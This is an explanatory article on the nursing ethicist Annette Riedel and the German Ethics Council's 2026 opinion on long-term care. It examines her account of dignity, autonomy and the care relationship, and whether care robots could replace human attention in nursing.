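# Annette Riedel on robots, digital technology and the care relationship in nursing

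## Who is Annette Riedel, and which of her texts bear on technology in care?

Annette Riedel is a German nursing scientist who works on the ethics of nursing, especially the care of old, chronically ill and dying people. She has been a professor at Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, near Stuttgart, since 2008. Since 2020 she has been a member of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), the independent body that advises Germany's parliament, government and public on ethical questions. Her work bears on the debate about robots and AI in nursing because much of it concerns the care relationship, which such machines might displace. This is the personal relationship between a carer and the person cared for, in which the carer notices a need, interprets it and responds to it. She has published very little on the machines themselves.

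### From geriatric nursing to the Ethics Council

Riedel trained as a geriatric nurse in Tübingen from 1988 to 1990 and then studied social pedagogy in Freiburg. *Abfrage Interessenerklärung*, her declaration of interests for the Council, lists her later jobs. She ran a vocational school for geriatric nurses until 1999, advised the city of Konstanz on services for old people for a year, and then spent eight years as officer for residential elder care at the Diakonie in Württemberg, a Protestant welfare organisation. In 2008 she completed her doctorate at Heidelberg and became professor of nursing science and ethics at Esslingen. She later earned a master's degree in palliative care, and in 2019 the University of Osnabrück awarded her the habilitation, the German qualification for a university chair.

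Riedel advises care institutions on ethical questions and sits on the ethics committee of the Ludwigsburg Clinic. She is also vice-chair of the ethics commission of the German Society for Nursing Science, which she joined in 2016.

In her profile on the German Ethics Council's website, *Annette Riedel*, she says she wants to bring the perspective of people who need help and care into the Council's debates, together with the principles of nursing ethics and "the importance of mindful care relationships". Her two areas of focus there are the ethics of nursing and care, and palliative and end-of-life care.

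Neither includes technology. In *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor*, a leaflet in which the Council introduced its members in late 2024, the philosopher Judith Simon writes that she works on the ethics of digitalisation and AI, and Aldo Faisal presents himself as the first computer scientist and engineer appointed to the Council. With these colleagues, a nursing ethicist has little reason to make robots her subject.

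### How the Council writes an opinion

The law provides for 26 Council members, drawn from the sciences, medicine, theology, philosophy, law and other fields. The president of the Bundestag, the German parliament, appoints them for four years and may reappoint each member once. The Bundestag proposes half the members and the government proposes the other half. Nobody who sits in a legislature or a government may join. In June 2024 the Bundestag confirmed only 12 of its 13 candidates, so the present Council began with 25 members. Riedel is in her second and last term.

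The Council's main product is the opinion (Stellungnahme), a long report with recommendations that it adopts as a body. In an online talk to a Swiss group on 28 April 2026, Riedel explained how the Council writes one (minutes by Augsburger 2026, *Protokoll Nationales Austauschtreffen*). At the start of each term, members propose topics in a public session, and the Council then chooses among them in private. An interdisciplinary working group drafts the text and repeatedly brings it to the full Council for discussion. At some point, outside experts speak at a public hearing. The process usually takes about two years.

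Riedel and three colleagues proposed the Council's opinion on long-term care (lasting help with daily life and health for people who depend on it, at home or in a care home) on 23 January 2025. The full Council discussed the subject for half a year and then set up a working group, which Riedel leads with the theologian Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl and the philosopher Mark Schweda. The hearing took place on 22 January 2026. In its announcement of the hearing, the German Ethics Council (2026) quoted Riedel, the opinion's spokesperson, as saying that the reform of care concerns everyone because anyone may one day need care or have to give it. The Council presented the finished text, *Langzeitpflege als gesellschaftliche Verantwortung* ("Long-term care as a responsibility of society"), on 2 December 2026. A photograph in Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Ethikrat* (2026) shows Riedel on the panel at the presentation.

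She probably shaped that opinion more than any other text the Council has issued since she joined, but an outsider cannot tell which sentences she wrote, which she argued against, and which she accepted so that an economist or a lawyer would agree to the rest. Because the opinion states the Council's position, it is better evidence of what Riedel was willing to have the Council adopt than of what she thinks.

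### Long-term care in Germany and the machines in it

At the end of 2023, the Federal Statistical Office counted about 5.7 million people in need of care in Germany. About 86 percent of them lived at home, where relatives provide most of the care, and the rest lived in care homes. Any account of technology in care that covers only nursing homes therefore leaves out most people in need of care.

Germany already has too few nursing staff, and the same office projected in 2024 that the shortfall would reach between 280,000 and 690,000 by 2049, across hospitals and long-term care. In her Swiss talk, Riedel described the shortage as a loop in which necessary care is not provided, quality falls, and the remaining nurses grow more dissatisfied with their work, which deepens the shortage. She also spoke of a "silent deprofessionalisation", meaning that the German formula for staffing care homes moves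 tasks to less qualified workers, while hardly any nurses with degrees go into long-term care.

Machines usually come up at this point in the argument. The German Ethics Council's web overview *Nursing and care* calls it a fundamental social issue how far robotics and other technical solutions may and should make up for missing staff. The page leaves the question open. It also combines two questions, how far such use is permissible ("may") and how far it is wise ("should"), and the answers could well differ from one device to the next.

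So it helps to say which devices. *Digitalisierung und Technisierung in der Pflege*, a working paper from the University of Münster, sorts them by construction into robotics, smart-home systems, and apps and software on mobile devices. For ethical purposes a division by task works better, because a robot that lifts a patient and a robot that chats with one are both robots and raise quite different worries. Four kinds matter here:

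- **Documentation software** records what a nurse has observed and done, and helps to plan what comes next. It touches the patient only indirectly, through the time it saves or costs.
- **Monitoring** covers fall sensors, alarm mats, cameras and devices that track pulse or breathing. They tell a carer that something has happened, or allow the carer to be elsewhere until it does.
- **Physical assistance** means lifting aids, robotic arms and machines that fetch and carry. They take over strain or errands, sometimes with a nurse beside them and sometimes without.
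- **Social robots** interact with people through speech, movement or touch, often to give company.

The first three are usually assistive systems, meaning devices or programs that support a task in care. Social robots come closest to substitution, the use of a machine in place of human attention, but any of the four can become a substitute. At the press conference on the Council's robotics opinion, Kuhlmey (2020) expressed concern about companion robots and also about monitoring, because relatives who can check on the person from a distance at any time might come to feel that they need not visit. Even a simple bedroom sensor can support care or replace a visit, depending on what the family does once it is installed.

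### What Riedel has written about technology

The Council's profile of Riedel lists eight publications from 2020 to 2024, and none of their titles mentions robots, digitalisation, technology or AI. Two concern palliative sedation in hospices, and two the wish to die and assisted suicide. One deals with old people with intellectual disabilities in hospital, one with ethics teaching for nurses, and one is a volume on moral distress, the strain on nurses who know what good care requires but cannot give it. The eighth is a large handbook of health care ethics.

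Riedel and Linde (2018) collected 21 chapters for practising nurses in *Ethische Reflexion in der Pflege*. Riedel wrote or co-wrote six of them, on subjects such as suffering, sustainability and the challenging behaviour of hospital patients with dementia. None of the 21 is about technology. The opening chapter, by the nursing scientist Hartmut Remmers, comes closest. He describes a 65-year-old woman at home on a ventilator, surrounded by a feeding pump, a suction device and a monitor for her vital signs. She has turned down a speech computer that she could control with her eyes. Instead, she and her nurses have memorised a numbered alphabet. The nurse calls out the letters in order, and the woman picks one by moving her eyelids.

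In Remmers's example, a woman depends on one machine for every breath and refuses another that would make full conversation easier. Remmers goes on to argue that the digitalisation of medicine matters ethically because it redirects doctors' attention from the patient's experience to data, and that it has no ethical significance in itself. Both the example and the argument are his. Riedel chose him as the author and published the chapter, but this does not show that she agrees with it.

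The same caution applies to the handbook *Ethik im Gesundheitswesen* (Riedel and Lehmeyer, 2022), which has more than sixty contributions on over a thousand pages. Two of them, both by specialists, are about technology. Kirsten Brukamp writes on safety and privacy with assistive technologies in the home, and Josef M. Huber on the use of technology between freedom, safety and new dependencies. Riedel wrote neither, but she is an author of ten other chapters, including two on moral distress and one on understanding people with dementia.

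In the foreword to the 2018 book, Riedel and Linde gave four reasons why nurses would face harder ethical questions in future: the vulnerability of the people they care for, the growing variety of values in society, demographic change and scarce resources. In the foreword to the 2022 book, Riedel and Lehmeyer gave a longer list of developments that call for a pause and for ethical reflection. It included rationing, cost pressure and a new item, "social and technical innovations". They do not say which innovations they mean.

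Her most specific mention of the subject dates from January 2025, when she and three colleagues argued to the Council for an opinion on long-term care. One slide of their presentation, *Das Wohl der pflegebedürftigen Menschen und der Pflegenden* (Riedel, Schlögl-Flierl and colleagues, 2025), lists current developments in the field. In the third bullet point, they note "trends towards mechanisation and digitalisation in nursing" (translated from German) without judging them. The four also cited the health ministry's digitalisation strategy and a 2019 study of assistive technologies by the association of statutory health insurers, so they evidently meant to take the matter seriously.

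On other occasions Riedel has not discussed technology, including some where it would have fitted. Nursing professors at Hochschule Esslingen each contributed a statement on the future of nursing to the university's *25 Jahre Pflegestudiengänge* (2024). In hers, Riedel called on nurses to help shape that future and stressed the need for nurses with degrees. Her introduction to the 2026 hearing, in the transcript *Ethische Herausforderungen in der häuslichen und stationären Langzeitpflege* (2026), deals with staffing, care left undone and the burdens on families. The next expert to speak, Christine Vogler of the German Nursing Council, brought up AI. Vogler argued that bad incentives and gaps in provision persist because nurses are not represented where the rules of the health system are made, and that AI will perpetuate these problems on a scale nobody can yet foresee. The minutes of Riedel's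 Swiss talk mention machines only as the subject of another German Ethics Council text, the 2023 opinion on AI, *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and machine").

Riedel's only direct statements on technology in these texts are one phrase in a foreword and one bullet point on a slide, both written with co-authors. These are too little to establish her position on robots. The Council's publication list is a selection, so an interview or lecture on care robots may well exist outside it.

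### Three kinds of source

The first sources to draw on are Riedel's own publications, talks and statements as spokesperson. In them she often discusses care but says almost nothing about machines. She shares the wording of co-written texts with her co-authors.

The second kind is Council texts adopted while she was a member, including *Mensch und Maschine* and the long-term care opinion. Both carry the authority of the whole Council. They show Riedel's view only in the weak sense described above, though the opinion whose drafting she led shows it somewhat more strongly.

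The third is inference from her nursing ethics. If good care requires a person to notice and interpret a need, one might infer that a machine that only detects a fall does not provide good care by itself. Such inferences can be strong, but they are not her own words, and her premises often allow more than one. Someone who values the care relationship might reject a lifting robot because it removes an opportunity for touch, or welcome it because it saves nurses time and protects their backs. Riedel has not said which she would choose, so every inference of this sort needs to be labelled as one.

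The Council's best-known statement on the subject, *Robotik für gute Pflege* (2020) ("Robotics for good care"), fits none of the three. It is dated 10 March 2020. Riedel had no vote on it, because the outgoing Council adopted it a few weeks before the newly appointed Council, which included her, took over that spring. In 2025 she and her colleagues listed it among the earlier opinions that theirs would follow, so she treats it as part of the background to her own work.

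## What does Riedel mean by good care?

Riedel gives her fullest account of good care in *Pflegeethik und der Auftrag der Pflege* ("Nursing ethics and the mandate of care"), a discussion article about residential homes for old people (Wöhlke and Riedel, 2023). She wrote it with Sabine Wöhlke, who works on health sciences and ethics in Hamburg. They describe what nurses owe the people they look after and conclude that nurses in German care homes mostly can no longer provide it.

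The article relies mainly on four concepts: vulnerability, dignity, autonomy and the care relationship. A person's dependence gives them a claim to care. Dignity limits what carers may do to that person, or leave undone. A dependent person still has autonomy but often needs support to exercise it, and a carer learns what this particular person needs through their relationship. This order is a reconstruction, since Wöhlke and Riedel do not present the concepts in this sequence or derive one from another, but their text supports each link.

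### Why dependence creates a claim

When Riedel introduced the topic at the German Ethics Council's hearing on long-term care in January 2026, she said that care points to "our personal vulnerability" and that people in need of care are also a very vulnerable part of society (Council transcript, translated). She needs both ideas. Shared vulnerability keeps care from looking like charity from the strong to the weak, and the greater vulnerability of people in need of care explains why a nurse owes a resident with dementia more than she owes a colleague.

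Wöhlke and Riedel conclude that because an old or sick person is vulnerable in a given situation, nurses must protect that person's dignity and human rights and demand that others do so too. They rely here on the code of ethics of the International Council of Nurses, under which a nurse's first professional responsibility is to people who need care now or will need it later.

A code can impose a duty without giving a reason for it. Georg Marckmann, then president of the German Academy for Ethics in Medicine, offered a reason in his foreword to the 2018 collection that Riedel and Linde edited. A sick person turns to someone who has the power to help. Nobody can promise her that the treatment will succeed, so she has to trust the helper's competence and integrity. Helpers earn this trust by putting her needs before their own interests. This is Marckmann's argument, but Wöhlke and Riedel worry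 about the same imbalance when they ask carers to reflect on their power.

They take this demand from care ethics, an approach that starts from dependence, attention and responsibility within relationships. Their version also includes the carer's self-care, which they consider essential to improving working conditions.

### What dignity rules out

Wöhlke and Riedel hold that nobody may treat a person as an object. They take this principle from a chapter by the gerontologist Andreas Kruse on how human and artificial intelligence work together, though they do not mention AI themselves. People can recognise one another as persons only if neither treats the other as a thing. Wöhlke and Riedel say that people with dementia often do not receive this recognition in practice.

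Their article shows what it would involve. Suppose a man with dementia pushes the nurse's hand away while she is washing him. If she sees him as a person, she interprets the gesture in light of the situation and who he is. Perhaps he is cold or ashamed, or does not know who she is. If she has stopped seeing him that way, she sees only an obstacle that delays her from washing eleven more people.

Carers can also violate dignity by doing nothing. Wöhlke and Riedel count it as a failure when a nurse has to ignore a call for help or leave someone alone in a room, which they describe as isolating that person.

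They use "dignity" in two senses. They treat dignity as inviolable, so nobody can lose it, but they also say that nurses "convey" it through respect, empathy and reliability, and that poor care can violate it. The two uses are compatible if dignity is both an unchanging worth and a claim to be treated accordingly, which others can fail to meet. The article does not include this explanation.

### Autonomy that needs other people

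Wöhlke and Riedel work with relational autonomy, the idea that people exercise self-determination with the support of others. Self-determination is often taken to mean deciding without interference, which would imply that a woman who needs help to get out of bed has lost much of hers. On the relational view, nurses have to balance protective care against autonomy and leave room for the person's own decisions.

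They apply the same idea to nurses. A nurse directs her own professional work, but always within relationships of mutual dependence. Fixed routines and excessive bureaucracy threaten her autonomy as much as the residents'.

Christine Vogler, who spoke after Riedel at the hearing, said that autonomy in long-term care is a matter of negotiation and needs communication, a relationship and, above all, time. She gave the example of a very old woman who wants to keep her morning ritual although it is risky. Without a continuing relationship, Vogler argued, such cases quickly turn into a choice between safety and freedom, even though the woman needs some of each. A nurse who knows her might find a way to make the ritual less dangerous, while one who doesn't know her and has only six minutes will probably forbid it or ignore the risk.

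### What the relationship is for

Riedel treats the care relationship as part of care itself. In January 2025, Riedel and colleagues put a proposal to the Council that described care as bodily and emotional relationship work, in contrast to "reductionist" understandings. At the hearing a year later, Riedel said that professional and family care both involve shaping a relationship, and often both involve the body.

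The relationship has a practical purpose. Wöhlke and Riedel say that nurses should weigh each measure with the person, fit it to that person's values and everyday life, and agree on it through respectful negotiation. A nurse cannot do this from a list of diagnoses. Two residents with the same trouble swallowing may want different things at lunch, and one of them may be unable to say what they want.

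Carers also enter areas that people normally keep private. Wöhlke and Riedel quote the medical ethicist Giovanni Maio, who places this work at the borders of taboo, shame and disgust. Trust partly determines whether being washed feels like help or an intrusion, and the two argue that trust can hardly develop when there are so few staff.

Noticing a need also takes training. Wöhlke and Riedel argue that poorly qualified assistants often fail to recognise what a person needs or to see their own mistakes. They report that 47 percent of staff in residential care were assistants and 49 percent were qualified nurses, and that Germany had 27 different training courses for assistants. Good care in Riedel's sense therefore takes more than warmth. In their 2018 preface, Riedel and Linde asked for professional knowledge combined with ethical reflection and an understanding of the situation. They added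 that most ethical decisions in nursing were informal and unsystematic. In their view, the resulting care may still be right, but the nurse cannot justify it.

### When nurses cannot give the care they owe

Wöhlke and Riedel cite nurses who report being responsible for more than fifty residents with only two assistants. Such a nurse knows what each resident needs but cannot provide it for most of them. She has to choose whom to help eat and drink, whom to lift into a wheelchair and whose call to ignore.

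This causes moral distress, which Wöhlke and Riedel call moral stress and define as having to carry out or omit care against one's own moral convictions. It differs from ordinary exhaustion, because a nurse who did not know what good care was, or did not mind failing to give it, could be just as tired without feeling this distress.

They describe how it then makes the nurse feel guilt, shame or anger and begin to doubt herself. To protect herself, she avoids certain situations and stops reflecting on her own work, and as a result she often no longer treats residents with proper dignity. Many nurses eventually see leaving the profession as the only way left to protect themselves, and the colleagues who stay have more residents each. This chain of effects is plausible, and Wöhlke and Riedel cite studies for several of its links, but their paper is a discussion article and does not measure how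 many nurses go through all of it.

At the hearing Riedel used a term from nursing research, "missed nursing care", which means that nurses leave out essential tasks, wholly or in part, or do them late. She said it affects the well-being and ultimately the dignity of those in need of care, and the moral integrity of the nurses. In her Swiss talk, as Augsburger recorded it, she linked it to hidden rationing. If nobody has openly decided that residents will get less care, whoever is on shift has to make the decision.

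### From a proposal to a minimum

In its December 2026 opinion, *Langzeitpflege als gesellschaftliche Verantwortung*, the Council demands much of this from the state. The idea developed in stages. In their January 2025 proposal, Riedel and colleagues listed dignity, well-being and self-determination for people in need of care. For professional and family carers they listed only well-being and quality of life, with moral distress as an example of what threatens them.

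At the hearing a year later, Riedel named well-being, dignity, self-determination and social participation for both groups. She gave reasons to worry about family carers in particular. She said that many find the task enriching, but many also have health problems, and they run a higher risk of needing care themselves or dying early. They often cut their working hours and lose income, which makes it harder to look after their own health.

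Riedel made the stronger claim when the German Ethics Council presented the opinion. She says in the Council's press release that the dignity, self-determination, well-being and participation of people in need of care, and of their carers, set a minimum that must hold even under scarcity. The AFP news agency's report, published by Unternehmen-Heute as *"Mindestmaß an Würde"* (2026), mentions this minimum only for people in need of care. The omission matters because, if the minimum didn't cover carers, a care home could meet its obligations to residents by wearing out its staff.

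The Council bases its account of good care on care ethics and the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. This approach judges how well people are doing by what they are actually able to do and be. Money and services matter as means, but people differ in what they can do with them. For example, two women might receive the same care allowance after a stroke. One lives on the ground floor near her daughter and still goes to choir practice. The other lives alone on the fourth floor without a lift and has stopped going out.

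Sen calls the things a person actually does or is "functionings", and the range of functionings open to her is her "capability". If one resident skips lunch because he is not hungry and another misses it because nobody had time to feed him, both go without lunch, but only the first could have eaten. Nussbaum went further by listing central capabilities and arguing that a just society must guarantee everyone a threshold level of each. In her view, having plenty of one capability does not make up for having too little of another. She also argued that care affects the caregiver's capabilities.

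The Council's minimum looks very much like a threshold of this kind. Each approach also covers something the other misses. If a daughter gives up her job to nurse her father, she may give him excellent care. Care ethics can explain what makes it excellent, and the capability approach shows what she has lost. But a nurse can't learn from a list of capabilities how to approach a frightened man in the bathroom.

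The opinion runs to more than a hundred pages and contains 31 recommendations. For families, the Council wants relief services throughout the country, advice that is easy to get, and better compensation for financial losses from caring. For nurses, it wants clearer and wider powers and a legal basis for new roles at master's level. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Deutscher Ethikrat sieht Pflege als "Prüfstein unserer Gesellschaftspolitik"* (2026), Riedel said that anyone who sees care purely as a question of cost misjudges its importance.

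### Is "dignity" too vague to decide anything?

In a 2003 editorial in the British Medical Journal, *Dignity is a useless concept*, the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either slogans or vague restatements of a more exact idea, respect for persons. Respecting persons means obtaining their informed consent, keeping their confidences, and not abusing them or discriminating against them. She thought medical ethics could drop the word "dignity" without losing anything.

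Wöhlke and Riedel note that medical ethics often equates dignity with respect for autonomy, and they want a wider concept, mainly because of dementia. They argue that dignity becomes central when a person's cognitive abilities decline and she depends on others. This is a good reply to anyone who reduces dignity to autonomy. They do not discuss Macklin, and their argument is a weaker reply to her because her ban on abuse also protects people who can no longer decide for themselves.

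Two assistants might wash a resident quickly and competently while ignoring him and chatting about their weekend. He has not refused anything or been injured, and nobody has revealed a secret. Wöhlke and Riedel can explain that this is wrong because the assistants are treating him as an object. Macklin could answer that "do not treat people as objects" is clearer than "respect their dignity", and she would have a point. But then the two sides would disagree only about wording, because Macklin would be keeping the rule that Wöhlke and Riedel care about.

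The more serious difficulty is that dignity can support both sides of a hard case, such as whether a nurse should let Vogler's old woman keep her risky ritual. Dignity is a reason to let her live as she likes, but also a reason not to leave her to fall. Riedel does not rely on dignity alone to settle such questions. Her 2018 book with Linde recommends case discussions and ethics rounds, in which a team weighs the considerations for a particular person. Dignity rules out some answers, such as locking the woman's door without discussing it with her, and the team has to choose among the rest.

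That approach is reasonable for running a ward but works less well as a national minimum, because inspectors and courts need to know when someone has fallen below it. Riedel's statement names four goods but sets no level for any of them. She knows such things are hard to check. In her Swiss talk, she remarked that inspections of German care homes often concentrate on structures and pay less attention to how care is given.

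### What is a minimum worth without staff?

Even if the standard were perfectly clear, the nurse with fifty residents and two assistants could not meet it. If people only have duties they can fulfil, it seems pointless to tell her that scarcity is no excuse. It may even be cruel, since moral distress comes from knowing a standard and failing to meet it, and the Council has just restated the standard.

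Riedel replies by directing the demand at politicians. In the press release, she makes them responsible for creating the conditions in which families, neighbourhoods and care services can provide good care. In 2023, Wöhlke and Riedel had similarly put the responsibility on society and the federal government. The Council also recommends that nurses not have to make rationing decisions alone. So when a resident goes without help because one nurse has fifty people to look after, the resident has still been wronged, but chiefly by those who decided on the staffing.

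This answers the charge of cruelty fairly well, but it doesn't settle how much the nurse herself still owes on such a shift. According to *Between care for others and self-care*, an article on intensive care nursing in the pandemic, there is consensus in nursing ethics only that nurses have some responsibility for their patients. How much depends on the situation and on how one weighs the moral principles involved.

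Riedel also replies that being able to work according to one's professional ethos contributes decisively to job satisfaction and to staying in the job. If she is right, better conditions would bring back some of the missing staff and make the minimum easier to meet. But the effect would have to be large, given the projected shortfall, and somebody would have to pay for better conditions before the effect appeared.

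The Council rejects turning Germany's care insurance, which covers part of the costs, into full insurance. Nils Goldschmidt, an economist on the Council, argued that full cover would mainly protect inheritable wealth and do little for people with low incomes. The Council prefers a mix of partial insurance, people's own means, private provision and tax-funded help for those who cannot pay. This may well be fairer, but changing who pays does not by itself increase the number of nurses.

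A harder problem is that the minimum also covers carers, whose well-being can conflict with that of residents. If a night nurse falls ill and the only available replacement has already worked six nights in a row, the home may be unable to protect both the replacement and the residents. Riedel's statement gives neither group priority. She told her Swiss audience that the opinion could not resolve every ethical conflict, and that nobody could predict how much it would influence politicians. While the shortage lasts, care homes will look for other ways to reach the minimum, including machines.

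## Can machines replace human attention in care?

Riedel has not answered this question in her own name. Her account of care supports the view that a machine can take over many of a nurse's tasks, but not the attention the nurse pays while doing them. A care home that automates the tasks may therefore lose the attention without meaning to. This argument is a reconstruction, and one of its premises comes from other people.

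### Technology at the January 2026 hearing

The Deutscher Ethikrat's hearing on long-term care gave Riedel an easy opportunity to talk about machines. According to the transcript, the sociologist Jutta Allmendinger, a Council member, said that digitalisation can already replace many skilled workers in medicine and asked the invited experts how far it could ease the nursing shortage, even if it could not end it.

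Christine Vogler replied that nurses hope for "appropriate" digitalisation but that it has mostly given them extra work. They do things once on paper and again on a computer to test whether the software works. She said apps for people in need of care had been legally possible for four years, but none was available. She also recalled that the head of a dressings manufacturer did not know whom in nursing to consult about new products and got only anecdotes from individual nurses. Vera Lux, president of the nurses' association DBfK, was more hopeful. She counted the low level of digitalisation among the burdens on nurses and expected AI and robotics to open up exciting fields of work.

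Riedel took no part in this exchange, and nobody in it said whether a machine could replace attention. She used her turns to ask about assisted suicide and the formula for staffing care homes. Vogler answered the second question by criticizing the idea that homes can provide care with any number and mix of staff. If that were true, she said, anyone could nurse. Riedel added that the Council had discussed whether deskilling makes the profession, and long-term care in particular, less attractive.

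This is the closest Riedel came to the subject. A formula that assigns tasks to less qualified workers could just as easily assign some of those tasks to a machine. Her unease about deskilling may therefore extend to robots, but this is a weak inference, since a lifting robot might leave a qualified nurse with more of the skilled work.

### The argument her account supports

Blage, in *Robotics and elderly care*, describes a "horror vision" in which a robot lifts care home residents out of bed and feeds them. They are clean and no longer hungry, but they get no emotional warmth at all. The robot has completed every task on the list, and most people would still say that something has gone wrong. Riedel's ethics can explain what it is:

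1. Good care includes being noticed and answered by someone who can take responsibility for the answer.
2. A machine can perform a task, but it cannot take responsibility for how it treats a person.
3. Washing, feeding and lifting are also occasions on which carers notice people.
4. So a machine that takes over one of these tasks can remove attention along with the work, unless somebody provides that attention in another way.

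The first premise is the closest to Riedel's own words, since she treats the care relationship as part of care. Manfred Schmidt, who chairs the residents' council of a church-run care home, said at the hearing that human contact matters most in care, because people need it to feel reasonably well and to be noticed. He was worried about investors buying care homes and did not mention robots. The phrase about responsibility is a small addition to Riedel's words. A nurse who misreads a frightened man's gesture can realise her mistake, apologise, act differently the next morning and explain herself to his daughter.

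Riedel does not state the second premise in these texts. Her colleague Hartmut Remmers comes close in *Pflege und (Roboter-)Technik* (2020), where he argues that a robot cannot fully take over a person's perspective. But he also accepts the analysis of facial expressions as a valid way to find out how someone with severe dementia feels. If software can do that analysis, a machine can do some of the noticing, perhaps better than a tired nurse. The premise is safer if it relies on responsibility alone. If a robot keeps washing a man who is afraid of it, the manufacturer, the home or the nurse on duty may have to answer for that, even if none of them was in the room.

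An example from Vogler supports the third premise, although she was talking about overloaded home care. On a normal morning round, a nurse visits a very old man at risk of pressure sores. A trained nurse spots the risk in seconds, but without consistent prevention it can lead to harm within days. The nurse can often check for it while washing or turning him. If a machine does the washing, somebody has to remember that the nurse used to check his heels during the wash, and check them at another time.

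Whether a machine reduces the attention residents receive depends on the home, so the conclusion is only that it can. The conclusion also doesn't apply to many machines. A cart that brings clean sheets to the ward takes away hardly any attention, because the nurse who used to fetch them was in the corridor, away from the residents.

### Remmers and Milford

Remmers wrote his text for a forum on care robotics in Munich in October 2019. His "substitution objection" applies when technology is meant to replace personal attention, physical closeness and therapeutic touch, the most basic parts of a care relationship. He thinks the feeling that "someone is there and catches me" has a value of its own that no technology can supply.

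Remmers also warns that people with fewer real human contacts could become isolated, which raises their risk of cognitive decline. Their isolation then becomes an argument for monitoring them more closely, which he calls paradoxical. Working with autonomous systems may also change nurses' attitude to the people they care for. He presents these as risks and gives no figures for how often they occur.

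Yet he considers it an ethically indisputable duty to develop service robots that relieve nurses of work that is hard on their bodies and nerves. This conflicts slightly with his defence of touch, because moving a woman from her bed to a wheelchair is both heavy work and physical closeness. He could reply that the machine should carry her weight while the nurse stays beside her and talks to her. That would also satisfy the reconstructed argument, as long as the home does not send the nurse elsewhere once the machine can move the woman without help.

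Stephen Milford, a theologian and bioethicist at the University of Basel, goes further. His interview with Reinboth (2026) is headlined *Pflegeroboter werden uns entmenschlichen* ("Care robots will dehumanise us"), and according to the subheading he does not mean only the people who need care. He accepts hospital robots that carry samples or might one day fold sheets, which he regards as tools, like a computer. He objects to humanoid robots cleaning up urine, faeces, spit and vomit, which he calls the dirty work. AIREC, one of the newest Japanese prototypes, is supposed to change incontinence pads, which Milford thinks no robot should ever do.

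His view comes from an illness during which his wife nursed him. It taught him that he needs a human being to care for him, though he admits that this certainty is unscientific. He rejects the idea that robots should do the ugly part of care while people keep the pleasant part. He thinks people should learn to help others in their vulnerability without embarrassment, and to be vulnerable in front of others themselves, so the carer also loses something when a machine takes over.

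Riedel also starts from the idea that everyone is vulnerable, but none of her texts draws Milford's conclusion from it. Milford half concedes a problem with that conclusion. He says that most of the people who do this work today come from abroad and cannot get what society would call better jobs, and that society often pushes them to its margins. If so, rich countries have already handed the dirty work to somebody else, and it is hard to ask those workers to carry on so that everyone else stays human. Milford would need to show that the rest of us would take a turn, or at least that we would pay and respect the people who do the work.

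### "Robots or no care at all"

The reconstructed argument compares a robot with an attentive nurse, but many people do not have such a nurse. The headline of ntv's *In Zukunft heißt es vielleicht* (2026), an interview with the Munich robotics professor Alexander König, raises this objection by suggesting that in future the choice may be between robots and no care at all.

Bernd Trost, who manages care homes around Frankfurt, told the hearing that for every 100 vacancies for qualified nurses, 49 people were looking for such a job in 2015 and 55 in 2023. Lux said that filling a post can take 180 days. Even when carers are present, they may not be attentive. Lux warned that understaffing makes violence against residents more likely, because staff are overwhelmed. A feeding robot would at least serve both residents in a shared room, whereas Schmidt remarked that carers, being human, tend to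 pick a favourite, which is hard on the other resident.

Much of this is right. If a man cannot reach his glass at three in the morning and nobody will come for an hour, a robot that hands it to him does him good. The argument is compatible with a machine being better than nothing, but it implies that he is still owed something after he has had his drink. Riedel holds that a minimum of dignity and well-being must be maintained even under scarcity. On that view, a home could be right to use the robot and still be failing him.

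According to an interview on caregiving robots published by MIRMI, the robotics institute in Munich, technology must at least maintain the quality of care. This is a demanding test if quality is measured against professional standards, as the interview suggests, but almost any working machine would pass if the comparison were with the care an understaffed home currently provides.

The shortage also depends on what employers decide to pay. Schmidt said that his home used its surplus to pay staff 50 cents more than the agreed rate and no longer has a staffing emergency. He added that this had hurt other homes, so his example does not show that all homes could do the same at once. Still, a manager who says there is nobody to hire may mean that nobody will take the job at the present wage, and once robots are in place, employers are under less pressure to raise it.

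For now, the machine this objection assumes is often unavailable too. König does not expect the big breakthrough before 2036. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports on one household that already has a robot's help, but describes home robots that are both useful and lifelike as still mostly a pipe dream. People who need care in the next few years will mostly have to get it from other people.

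### People who would rather have a machine

Some people don't want to be noticed while someone cleans them, which is an objection to the first premise. Milford takes this objection seriously. He says he would find being noticed embarrassing himself, and that he ought to practise coping with it.

Reinboth asked Milford what entitles him to tell people what they should want. Milford answered that society sometimes forces people to do things for the common good, as with seat belts and speed limits, and that rules already govern how much space and food people in care must get. The second comparison works against him because those rules bind the care home, not the resident. The home must offer lunch, but the resident need not eat it. Similarly, the law could require homes to offer a human being for intimate care and leave residents free to decline.

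It also matters who is using the machine. People who can no longer clean themselves but can operate a toilet with a built-in wash don't need anyone in the bathroom, and few would call that dehumanising. Engineers are working on robots that help people comb their hair, brush their teeth or shave without taking over the whole task. Such devices give people back something they used to do alone, and Riedel's relational view of autonomy gives no reason to refuse them this. Using a robot to wash a passive person on a schedule set by the home is different, even if the hardware is the same.

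Preferences also vary widely. One of Reinboth's readers wrote that living at home with robots would not be a bad alternative for her if human carers also visited. A woman in the audience at the Munich forum was outraged by the idea and said she would rather die in good time than be parked somewhere with a robot. Remmers insists that devices be installed in a person's home only if she wants them. He also warns that care insurance could oblige people to accept technical aids in place of personal help. A preference may also result from the staff shortage. A woman who has had a different stranger wash her every morning for a year may well choose the machine, but she might have chosen otherwise if the same nurse had come each day.

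Her choice should still count, but the reconstructed argument implies that her carers now have to find another time to notice how she is, perhaps over coffee once she is dressed.

### Does a robot leave more time for people?

Supporters of care technology often say that it will increase human contact. The ethicist Arne Manzeschke, who heads an institute for nursing research in Nuremberg, argues in katholisch.at's *Pflege der Zukunft braucht "intelligenten Mix aus Mensch und Technik"* that technology should promote human closeness and give people time to attend to those in need of care. If that happened, good planning would avoid the danger described in the fourth step of the argument.

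The early lifting robots did not save time. ROBEAR, from 2015, weighed 140 kilograms and never got past the prototype stage. The smaller Hug failed in tests in Japanese care homes. OTS's *Pflegeroboter neu gedacht, frei von Hype* (2026) reports that both were time-consuming and awkward to move. In fieldwork at a Japanese care home for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright found that staff gave up on Hug within days, partly because wheeling it from room to room cut into their time with residents. These problems were specific to particular machines, and a lighter and faster one might do better.

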